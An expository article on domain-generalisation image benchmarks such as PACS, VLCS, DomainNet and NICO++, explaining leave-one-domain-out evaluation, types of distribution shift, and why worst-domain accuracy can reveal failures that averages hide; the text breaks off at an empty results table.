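# Domain-generalisation benchmarks and the case for reporting worst-domain accuracy

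## What a domain-generalisation benchmark measures and how its scores are computed

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a classifier on labelled data from several sources, called domains, so that it also works on data from a domain not used in training. A benchmark for it consists of images sorted by domain, a common set of labels, and a protocol for training on some domains and testing on another. Photographs and pencil sketches of the same objects can be two domains, and so can the scans of two hospitals. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, which covers both what the images look like and how their appearance relates to the label.

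A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, gives two typical cases. A developer trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then supplies it to others, or trains an animal recogniser on pictures from one set of automatic cameras and then installs it on new ones. On all ten datasets, ordinary training gave substantially lower accuracy with the shift than without it.

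### Spurious correlations and ordinary training

One cause of such drops is spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that helps prediction in the training domains but can weaken or reverse in others. The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat it. A model that relies on the tube scores well on these images but misses untreated patients.

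Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the size of this effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and found that cases without a tube were very common among the pneumothoraces it had missed. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a tube, and 80% did. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.77 for those without.

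The same shortcut can make a classifier perform differently on different groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined pneumothorax classifiers using data in which chest tubes were more common in one sex than in the other. The classifiers performed significantly differently on men and women, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data for chest tubes. They attribute a large part of the original gap to the tubes.

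Ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid such a shortcut. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the training images from all domains and looks for the classifier *f* with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong prediction. Any feature that lowers this sum is useful to ERM, whether it is the edge of a collapsed lung or a plastic tube. The lung edge is what researchers call a domain-general feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. The tube is not: in an emergency department that takes X-rays before treatment, it would carry no information at all. Many domain-generalisation algorithms are attempts to use the differences between training domains to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

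### Where the question came from

Research on domain generalisation began with a problem in diagnosing leukaemia. A pathologist first has to pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from thousands of measured cells, and the measurements vary from patient to patient. In 2011 Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, asked whether a program could learn this task from patients whose cells an expert had labelled and then do it for a new patient. They treated each patient as a domain, training on 10 and testing on 25 others. Their method mislabelled 2.29% of the new patients' cells, and a standard classifier trained on the pooled data mislabelled 2.32%, so pooling was already hard to beat.

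Two years later Muandet and colleagues contrasted domain generalisation with domain adaptation. In adaptation the developer has data from the target domain, often without labels, and fits the classifier to it. That work has to start again for every new patient. In domain generalisation the developer trains once and sees nothing of the target domain while doing so. (The 2011 method sat slightly to one side of this: its classifier took the new patient's unlabelled cells as an extra input, though it needed no retraining. Image benchmarks normally do without even that.)

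Muandet and colleagues also reported results for 30 transplant patients, leaving each one out in turn. A pooled classifier on the raw data averaged 92.03% accuracy with a spread of 8.21 points, and their best variant averaged 94.80% with a spread of 3.81. The average rose by less than three points while the spread fell by more than half, a larger change that the averages alone would not show.

### Leave-one-domain-out, step by step

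Image benchmarks adopted this procedure as their standard, leaving out each domain in turn rather than each patient. It is called leave-one-domain-out. The details below follow *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), whose DomainBed software most later work uses. The example is PACS, a dataset with four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches.

1. The researcher holds out one domain, say sketches. No sketch enters training.
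2. The researcher splits each of the other three domains into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and trains the algorithm under study on the larger parts.
3. Training depends on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that somebody must fix beforehand. The researcher draws 20 random combinations, trains a model with each, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the validation images. This is training-domain validation. Oracle selection, which picks the model by its accuracy on sketches, uses information that a real developer would not have.
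4. The selected model classifies the sketches, with no further adjustment. Its accuracy is the score for that domain.
5. Sketches go back into the training pool, another domain comes out, and everything from the second step onwards runs again, including the search for hyperparameters.
6. When each domain has had its turn, the researcher combines the scores.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat the procedure three times with fresh random choices. Evaluating one algorithm on PACS therefore requires training 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 models, 12 of which contribute to the reported result. Current work still follows this pattern. For instance, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reserves 20% of each training domain for validation, runs three random seeds and reports the mean over the held-out domains as the score for a dataset.

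### Average and worst-domain accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has *N* domains. Write $a_k$ for the accuracy on domain *k* of the model that algorithm *A* produced from the other *N* − 1. The two summary scores are

$$\text{average}(A)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}a_k,\qquad \text{worst-domain}(A)=\min_{k}\,a_k .$$

Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, write the same quantities as errors, so their worst case is the largest error instead of the smallest accuracy. The mean is unweighted, so a domain with a thousand images counts as much as one with four thousand.

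Four invented methods on a benchmark with four domains show how much the average leaves open.

| Method | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Average | Worst domain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 17.3 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | 95 | 80 | 75 | 8.7 |
| D | 85 | 85 | 85 | 65 | 80 | 65 | 8.7 |

All four methods would tie on a leaderboard that ranks them by average score. Method A scores 90 on three domains and 50 on the fourth, as one would expect from a model that relies on a correlation shared by most domains but absent from the last. The fourth domain could also simply be harder, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

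The last column follows a suggestion in *DGSAM* (2025), which reports the standard deviation across held-out domains alongside the usual average. The standard deviation distinguishes A from B but not C from D, because it treats one unusually good domain and one unusually bad one alike. The minimum, by contrast, ignores every domain except the lowest-scoring one.

The choice of summary can also change the ranking of real results. On VLCS, a benchmark built from four collections of photographs, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained scores of 97.7, 64.3, 73.4 and 74.6 with ERM. They compared these with the published scores of an earlier method, G2DM, which were 95.5, 67.6, 69.4 and 71.1. ERM has the higher average (77.5 against 75.9), but G2DM has the higher worst-domain score (67.6 against 64.3). Because the scores come from two different implementations, they do not establish which algorithm is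 better.

According to *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023), papers usually report the score on each held-out domain as well as the average. Readers can therefore often find the lowest score themselves. With repeated runs, one can either average each domain's score over the runs and take the lowest average, or take the lowest score in each run and average those. The second figure is never higher than the first, and it is lower when no single domain comes last in every run. Readers can calculate only the first from tables that give only means over runs, as DomainBed's do.

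When authors combine datasets, they average the scores again. In DomainBed, ERM's overall score of 66.6% is the mean of seven dataset averages that range from 40.9% to 98.0%. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo warn that averaging across datasets can hide important variation.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Under leave-one-domain-out, the four scores in a row of the table belong to four different models. Method A produced one model without domain 1, which scored 90 there, another without domain 2, and so on, so no single classifier scored 90, 90, 90 and 50. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that these models differ in their training data and can also differ in their hyperparameters, because each held-out domain gets its own search. Hwang and colleagues observe that the protocol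 uses the four models only to choose an algorithm, and that the deployed model is a new one, trained with that algorithm on all the available domains.

Worst-domain accuracy in this sense describes a training method. If the score of 50 was for sketches, the method trained a classifier on paintings, cartoons and photos that gets half of the sketches wrong. The deployed model may do much better on sketches, since it has trained on them. The low score may not be the method's fault, because holding out sketches removes them from training, and the other three domains may contain too little line drawing for any method to learn from.

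A buyer would like to know how the final model performs on the most difficult domain it will ever meet. Hwang and colleagues define this ideal measure as that model's largest error over all possible domains. Nobody can compute it for a real application, and to study it they had to modify existing datasets to provide many more domains. The lowest of four leave-one-out scores is a stand-in for this measure, and it comes from a different model than the final one.

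A second design trains one model and tests it on several unseen domains. The 2011 blood-cell experiment worked this way, with one classifier and 25 new patients, and so does the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, which keeps some cameras for training and others for testing. Here the minimum is one model's accuracy on the patient or camera where it does worst. Yu and colleagues argue for more such testing, partly because developers want a model that copes with many new domains and partly because it is harder to tune hyperparameters to several test domains at once. Most of the usual image datasets have only four domains, so holding out two or three leaves little to train on. On two datasets with six domains, Yu and colleagues hold out two at a time, so a minimum over all six would still combine results from three models.

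Worst-group accuracy is also computed for a single model, but the groups are parts of one test set, and the training data usually contain all of them. A group is often a combination of a label and a background attribute, such as pneumothorax without a chest tube. Koh and colleagues call the underlying problem subpopulation shift, where the test domains all occur in training but in different proportions. In their example, a model that identifies land use from satellite images has a worst-region accuracy of 32.8%, in Africa, compared with 55.3% in the Americas. The developer can respond by collecting more African images or giving them more weight, but neither is possible for an unseen domain.

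Reporting practice differs between these settings. Koh and colleagues note that researchers typically aim for low average error in domain generalisation and low worst-group error in subpopulation shift. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) lists both average and worst-case performance over held-out domains as common measures, and finds the worst case mainly in research on subpopulation shift and causal inference. Two papers that report a "worst case" may therefore have measured different things.

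### Why a user would care about the lowest score

A hospital that buys a classifier uses it in one domain, so its patients are affected by the accuracy there, not by the average over other hospitals. If the four domains in the table were hospitals, method A would do better than method B at three of them and be wrong half the time at the fourth. A hospital that cannot tell in advance which of the four it resembles has a good reason to ask for the lowest accuracy across domains.

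Errors also often differ in how much harm they do. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening and a treated one usually benign, so the chest X-ray model was weakest where a miss would do the most harm. In a separate set of hip X-rays, a model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The researchers expect such gaps to be common in medicine, because serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease and a rare subset has little effect on an average. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse on particular diagnoses in newer models that process both images and text.

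For other users, the average is the right measure. An ecologist who runs one classifier over hundreds of cameras to count animals cares about total errors, and may tolerate poor accuracy on a few cameras. The average also has a formal justification. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that patients are drawn at random from one population, and took as their objective the expected error on the next patient, which an average over held-out patients estimates. That assumption is reasonable for patients at a clinic but harder to defend for paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches, which a benchmark's designers chose by hand.

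## How the domains differ in PACS, VLCS, ColoredMNIST and the other standard datasets

Image benchmarks for domain generalisation differ in what separates one domain from the next. Domains differ by photo collection in VLCS, by picture style in PACS, and by camera location in Terra Incognita. In ColoredMNIST the domains contain similar pictures but relate colour to the label differently. A model can therefore fail on a held-out domain because the pictures look unfamiliar, or because a feature it relied on no longer predicts the label.

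The table lists the seven datasets in DomainBed, with the sizes that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | Source collection of the photographs |
| PACS | Art paintings, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | Style of depiction |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photos | 65 | 15,588 | Style of depiction |
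| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 | Style of depiction |
| Terra Incognita | Four camera locations | 10 | 24,788 | Place |
| Rotated MNIST | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 10 | 70,000 | Angle of the digit |
| ColoredMNIST | Three settings of the link between colour and label | 2 | 70,000 | What colour says about the label |

### Photographs in VLCS, paintings and drawings in PACS

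VLCS goes back to research on dataset bias, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) recount in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. In 2011 Torralba and Efros pointed out how much popular photo collections differ because of how people gathered them. Recognition models that did well on one collection did poorly on others. VLCS, which later papers usually credit to Fang, Xu and Rockmore (2013), treats four such collections as domains and uses five classes found in all of them: bird, car, chair, dog and person.

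Li and colleagues considered VLCS and similar benchmarks too easy. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network on the pooled training domains, it averaged 72.0% on VLCS, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 68.6%. They also found the task poorly motivated, because a developer who lacks photographs of some kind can usually collect more, whereas sketches and paintings in a given style are scarcer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are not convinced, and point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a small set of them.

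Li and colleagues built PACS from the classes that occur in all of their sources, which were Caltech256 (photos), Sketchy and TU-Berlin (sketches), and Google Images (paintings, cartoons and some of the photos). The seven shared classes are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

They then compared PACS with VLCS in two ways. First, they trained one classifier within a domain and another on the remaining three, and tested both on that domain. Training on the other domains lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS. Second, they averaged the features that a pretrained network computes for each domain's images, turned each average into a probability distribution, and measured the divergence between training and test domains. The divergence was clearly larger for PACS. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the PACS images separated by domain, while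 the VLCS images mostly mixed.

The four PACS domains differ in size. *Fuse and Attend*, a 2022 paper on art and sketches, lists 3,929 sketches, 2,344 cartoons, 2,048 paintings and 1,670 photos. Holding out the sketches removes 39% of the images and leaves 6,062 for training, whereas holding out the photos leaves 8,321. Sketches look least like the other domains, and the model tested on them also has the least training data. All nine methods that Li and colleagues tested scored lowest on sketches and highest on photos.

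The easy photo domain affected the ranking by average. One of the nine was a method that Muandet and colleagues had published in 2013. It averaged 68.0% on PACS, ahead of the pooled fine-tuned network at 67.1%, but it scored only 51.1% on sketches and the pooled network scored 54.1%. Li and colleagues put the older method's good average down mostly to the photos, and called these the least useful test because photos are already abundant. (The two methods also differed in how they obtained their features, so the comparison does not isolate the algorithm.)

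### The larger collections and the synthetic digits

Office-Home (Venkateswara et al., 2017) and DomainNet (Peng et al., 2019) follow the design of PACS but have many more classes. Office-Home averages 60 images per class in each domain, compared with about 280 in DomainNet and 360 in PACS.

DomainNet's domains differ widely in difficulty. In the first version of the DomainBed results, ERM scored 60.6% on real photos and 12.8% on quick drawings. All nine algorithms did worst on quick drawings, so worst-domain accuracy on DomainNet is in practice accuracy on that domain.

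Terra Incognita comes closest to a real application. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) assembled it from photographs taken by camera traps, which are automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. DomainBed uses four of the camera locations as domains. Because the cameras don't move, the pictures in each domain share much of their background. A model can learn which animals tend to appear against which background, but this doesn't help at a new site.

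Ghifary and colleagues (2015) made Rotated MNIST by rotating handwritten digits to six angles. The usual version draws all six domains from the same 1,000 digits, so a test digit has already appeared in training at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this a leak of test data and instead divide all 70,000 digits among the domains. A model tested at 30° has trained on digits at 15° and 45°, but one tested at 0° or 75° has trained on neighbouring angles on only one side. ERM's accuracy was lowest at the ends of the range, with 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°, compared with about 99% in between.

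In ColoredMNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, handwritten digits appear in one of two colours, and the colour helps to predict the label. The relation between colour and label varies across domains and reverses in one of them.

### New pictures or a new link to the label

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish ColoredMNIST from the other six datasets, where they write that the domain changes the distribution of images but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a photo and a sketch of a giraffe are both labelled "giraffe". In ColoredMNIST, the same red digit is likely to have one label in one domain and the other label in another.

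In the usual notation, *X* is the image and *Y* is the label. A covariate shift occurs when *P(X)* changes between domains while *P(Y | X)* stays fixed. If *P(Y | X)* changes, some papers call it concept shift and others call it posterior drift.

Under covariate shift, a classifier that gives every image its most probable label has the highest possible accuracy in every domain, and therefore the highest average and worst-domain accuracy. A trade-off between the two can arise only among imperfect classifiers. Under posterior drift, there may be a trade-off even for an ideal classifier, because the label that is right for an image in most domains is wrong in another.

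A model can still learn spurious correlations under covariate shift, because *P(Y | X)* refers to the whole image and the model may use only part of it. Suppose the horses in a set of photos mostly stand on grass, while the sketches have no background. Every label is correct in both domains, but grass predicts "horse" only in the photos. To detect such cases, researchers have to compare features as well as whole images.

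### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, define two kinds of shift in terms of features. They assume that some features of an image determine its label and that others do not. The colour of an aeroplane, for example, has no bearing on whether it is an aeroplane. Take a feature *z* of this second sort, and let *p(z)* and *q(z)* be its densities in the training and test data. The set *S* contains the features that occur in only one of the two, and *T* those that occur in both. Then

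$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}\big|p(z)-q(z)\big|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz .$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, is the share of each side's data with features that the other side lacks, averaged over the two sides. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, is the change between the two sides in how shared features relate to the label. The square root in its formula gives more weight to features that are common on both sides. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

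In an invented example, half of the digits are red and half are green in both the training and test domains. A red digit has label 1 with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, and a green digit has label 1 with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 in testing. Both colours appear in both domains, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probabilities of the two labels change by 0.8 each, and their sum of 1.6 is multiplied by a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 to give 0.8. Adding the results for the two colours and halving gives a correlation shift of 0.8. If all test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

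A dataset cannot score high on both measures. The sum over labels is at most 2, and √(*pq*) is at most (*p* + *q*)/2, so the correlation shift cannot exceed 1 − $D_{\text{div}}$, the average share of the data whose features occur in both distributions. Ye and colleagues observed this trade-off when adding blue to the coloured digits lowered the estimated correlation shift.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction. It describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable correlated with both the label and some of the features.

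Ye and colleagues estimate the densities because they can't be observed directly in the images. They train a neural network to classify whether an image and its label come from the training or the test data. They balance the classes first, so the measures ignore differences in how common each class is. The network has to find features that differ between the training and test data, either in frequency or in their relation to the label. The researchers reduce each image to eight such features and fit a smooth density to the training data and another to the test data. Regions where one density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are clearly above zero count towards correlation shift.

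Tests of the method used coloured digits whose shift could be controlled. As the colour–label link in the test data moved closer to the one in training, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 through 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18 to 0, with no diversity shift at any step. When the test digits were blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the estimated correlation shift was 0.

The appendix of *OoD-Bench* gives these estimates for existing datasets, as means over five runs with standard errors:

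| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from five hospitals) | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA (modified) | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
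| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

VLCS and Rotated MNIST are not among the datasets they measured.

Two of the datasets with correlation shift contain real photographs, which Ye and colleagues arranged to imitate ColoredMNIST. In their version of NICO, the task is to distinguish animals from vehicles. One training domain has 400 animals in forest and 10 on snow, with the numbers reversed for vehicles, while the test domain has 90 animals on snow and 10 in forest. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair. One training domain has 462 blond men and 11,671 blond women, whereas the test domain has equal numbers.

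ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet, the large photo collection on which most image models are first trained. The two datasets look alike to people, but the estimated correlation shift between them is almost as large as in ColoredMNIST, so this kind of shift can occur without anyone designing it.

The estimates are better at showing which kind of shift dominates than how large it is. The Camelyon17 estimate is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error is almost as large as the estimate itself. When Ye and colleagues tried four networks on PACS, individual estimates of diversity shift ranged from 0.49 to 2.68, but correlation shift never rose above 0.02. They also warn that the size of a shift does not measure difficulty.

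The near-zero correlation shift in PACS is consistent with shared features keeping their meaning across domains, but it is weaker evidence for this than it looks. PACS has a diversity shift of 0.81, so the formula limits its correlation shift to at most 0.19. For Terra Incognita, the limit is 0.08. The estimate for PACS would be similarly low if its domains shared few features and those features changed meaning. Office-Home gives firmer support because its low diversity shift allows a large correlation shift, yet the estimate is still zero.

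### NICO++ and the case against four domains

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, measure similar quantities but reach a different picture of the standard datasets. Their covariate-shift metric looks at how often two classifiers disagree, and takes the largest gap between training and test images that any pair of classifiers can produce. For concept shift they compare the correct labelling rule of the training domain, $f_{\text{tr}}$, with that of the test domain, $f_{\text{te}}$. The larger of their two versions is

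$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}=\max\big\{L_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}}),\;L_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}})\big\},$$

where $L_{\text{tr}}$ and $L_{\text{te}}$ are the average losses on training and test images. With a loss of 1 for every disagreement, this is the share of images to which the two rules give different labels.

On this metric, concept shift is 0.54 for PACS, 0.52 for VLCS, 0.51 for Office-Home and 0.61 for DomainNet. These scores combine real changes in the relationship between images and labels with models' failures to recognise unfamiliar pictures, because Zhang and colleagues cannot observe the true labelling rules and use models trained on the source and target domains instead. If a model trained on the other three PACS domains mistakes a sketched horse for a dog, the error counts as a difference in labelling rules. The PACS score therefore does not mean that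 the rules for photos and sketches disagree about half of the time, since a person would label both kinds of picture in the same way.

The estimates for PACS must be too high, because they conflict with reported accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier's test error is at least the concept shift minus the covariate shift minus its training error. Their estimates for PACS, a concept shift of 0.537 and a covariate shift of 0.325, imply an error of at least 21% for any classifier that fits the training domains perfectly. Yet *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% on the held-out domains, using a linear classifier on top of the large pretrained image model CLIP. CLIP's training data may well have included sketches, but earlier exposure could not produce that score if the labelling rules conflicted.

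Zhang and colleagues' criticism of the benchmarks' design does not depend on this metric. Like Yu and colleagues, they want to test each trained model on several unseen domains, and four to six domains are too few for that. They add that the standard deviation across held-out domains means little under leave-one-domain-out evaluation, and the same objection applies to the minimum.

The NICO++ dataset has 80 categories and about 232,000 photographs, selected from over a million search results. Two annotators had to agree on each image. All categories share ten domains, including grass, water, rock, autumn and dim light, and each category has ten more of its own. The standard test uses six of the shared domains. In each of three rounds, researchers train a model on four of them and test it on the other two.

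They also trained a reference model with data from the test domains, which helps to distinguish domains that are difficult in themselves from those with a large shift. Both models did worst on the water domain, where ERM scored 71.0% and the reference model 86.2%. In dim light, ERM scored 72.4% and the reference model 89.3%. The shift therefore reduced accuracy more in dim light (by 16.9 points, against 15.2 in water), although the reported worst-domain accuracy would be the figure for water. PACS and VLCS results seldom include such a reference model.

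More data and domains also made the scores more consistent across random seeds. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy was 0.82 points on PACS and 0.10 on NICO++. Even so, the best of the 20 methods tested depended on whether they were ranked by average or minimum accuracy. The method with the highest average (79.2%) had a minimum of 72.8%, while the one with the highest minimum (73.2%) had an average of 78.6%.

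### Does covariate shift explain why ERM is hard to beat?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM by a clear margin. Zhu and colleagues think the choice of datasets is a main reason. Most benchmarks consist of images, and in image tasks one classifier can be right in every domain. When that is so, the data can be pooled without losing useful information, because knowing which domain a picture comes from doesn't help classify it.

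Pooled ERM learns a function *f(x)* of the input alone. Domain-informed ERM learns *f(x, m)*, where *m* is a description of the domain that is also available at test time, such as the words "a pencil sketch". With unlimited data and flexible enough models, the two provably have the same lowest possible error under covariate shift.

The description can help under posterior drift. Suppose that for every input and description, the best answer is more probable than the runner-up by at least γ, and that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input have different best answers with probability at least ε. Then the lowest possible error of pooled ERM is at least γε/2 higher than that of a predictor that uses the description. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the difference is at least 5 percentage points.

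The experiments agree with the theory. On PACS, adding the description raised accuracy by between 0 and 1.6 points, and within each family of pretrained models, the larger model gained less. The largest gain was on a dataset of sentence sentiment ratings, where annotators often disagreed. Each annotator is a domain, and the description is a profile of details such as age, region and income. Pooled ERM predicted 49.1% of the ratings correctly, and domain-informed ERM predicted 90.5%. The profile has twelve entries, so it may come close to identifying individual annotators, which would make the task easier than predicting a stranger's ratings.

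This evidence supports only part of the explanation. On the sentiment data, where posterior drift is present, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, no better than pooled ERM. If covariate shift were the reason the usual domain-generalisation algorithms fail to beat ERM, these three should have beaten it here. The gain came from giving the model extra information of a kind that standard image benchmarks do not provide at test time.

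The comparisons by Ye and colleagues support the same conclusion. On ColoredMNIST, several algorithms clearly beat ERM. IRM reached 60.2% accuracy against ERM's 29.9% when the researchers chose hyperparameters on test-domain data. On the photographs of CelebA and NICO, which also have correlation shift, no algorithm beat ERM by a large margin. No algorithm consistently beat ERM across both kinds of shift.

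The proof concerns the best classifier that unlimited data would allow, but ERM is far from that on several image datasets, averaging 47.2% on Terra Incognita and 41.2% on DomainNet. Covariate shift means that a much better classifier using only the images could exist, but it does not explain why other algorithms have failed to get closer to it with the same three or five training domains. Zhu and colleagues give a small example of the difficulty. In one domain the inputs lie between 0 and 2 and the label changes at 1, and in another they lie between 4 and 6 and the label changes at 5. One rule fits both domains perfectly, but a learner could not work out from the first where the label changes in the second.

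Zhu and colleagues keep the objective of the 2011 paper, which corresponds to the average, and leave the worst case to future work. However, one of their experiments, on product reviews from WILDS in which each reviewer is a domain, reports the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile as well as the mean. Adding other reviews by the same person raised the mean from 72.2% to 73.4% and the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. In earlier results they quote for the same data, the LISA method had a lower mean than ERM (70.7% against 72.0%) but a slightly higher 10th percentile (54.7% against 54.2%), though the 10th-percentile difference was smaller than the reported error.

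## What theory says the average and the minimum can show

Average accuracy and worst-domain accuracy correspond to two different objectives. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a classifier *f* in domain *e*, meaning its expected loss there. If every mistake costs 1, the risk is the error rate. The average goes with the objective

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\big],$$

where $Q$ is a probability distribution over domains. The minimum goes with

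$$\min_{f}\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\,R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of possible domains.

### What each objective assumes about the next domain

The average-case objective assumes that the next domain is drawn at random from the same distribution as the training domains. The worst-case objective assigns no probabilities to domains and assumes only that the next one belongs to a given set, so the worst case depends on how large that set is. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that the worst-case problem cannot be solved from a finite number of training domains without restricting how domains may differ.

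The mean error over held-out domains is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk, but Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, point out that the worst-case risk typically has none. They also connect the two risks. For a domain drawn at random from $Q$, with probability at least 1 − κ,

$$R^e(f)\;\le\;\bar R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[R^e(f)\big]},$$

where $\bar R(f)$ is the expected risk. Suppose a classifier's mean error is 20% and its standard deviation across domains is 10 points. With κ = 0.1 the standard deviation counts three times, so the error is at most 50% in at least nine domains out of ten. With a standard deviation of 2 points the limit would be 26%. This gives a use to the standard deviations that some papers report, although four domains are too few to estimate one well.

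Li, Gouk and Hospedales's worst-case bound rises and falls with their bound on the average, so they suggest that a tuning strategy that works for the average should also work for the worst case. But two methods with the same average can still differ widely in their minima.

### GroupDRO and quantile risk

The best-known way to train for the second objective is group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted it to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The training data come in known groups, which in domain generalisation are the training domains, and the test distribution can be any mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The objective therefore reduces to minimising the highest group loss.

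This objective can fail when a large network memorises its training data. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so GroupDRO has almost no loss left to reduce. This happened when Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA portraits, where blond men were rare. With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new images. A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented memorisation. GroupDRO then reached 86.7% in the worst group and 93.5% on average, while ERM with the same kind of penalty reached 37.8% and 95.8%.

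Blond men did appear in the training data, unlike an unseen domain. ColoredMNIST shows how minimising error on the worst training domain can fail on an unseen one. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the digits in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain. A classifier that uses only colour therefore has an error of at most 20% in either training domain, compared with 25% for one that uses only shape. Choosing between them by their error on the worst training domain selects the colour classifier, which is wrong on about 90% of the digits in the third domain, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

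Eastwood and colleagues propose a position between the two objectives, called quantile risk minimisation. The researcher chooses a probability α and looks for the classifier with the smallest *t* such that

$$\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\le t\big]\;\ge\;\alpha .$$

With α = 0.9, the classifier's risk is at most *t* in nine domains out of ten. Setting α to 1 gives the worst case over all domains with any probability of occurring, and setting it to 0.5 gives the median, which equals the average when the risks are spread symmetrically. Since $Q$ is unknown, the algorithm fits a smooth curve to the risks on the training domains and minimises the α-quantile of that curve. The curve extends beyond the highest training risk, which allows for test domains worse than any seen in training.

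They tested this on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, which has 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives losses, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean loss | 90th percentile | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
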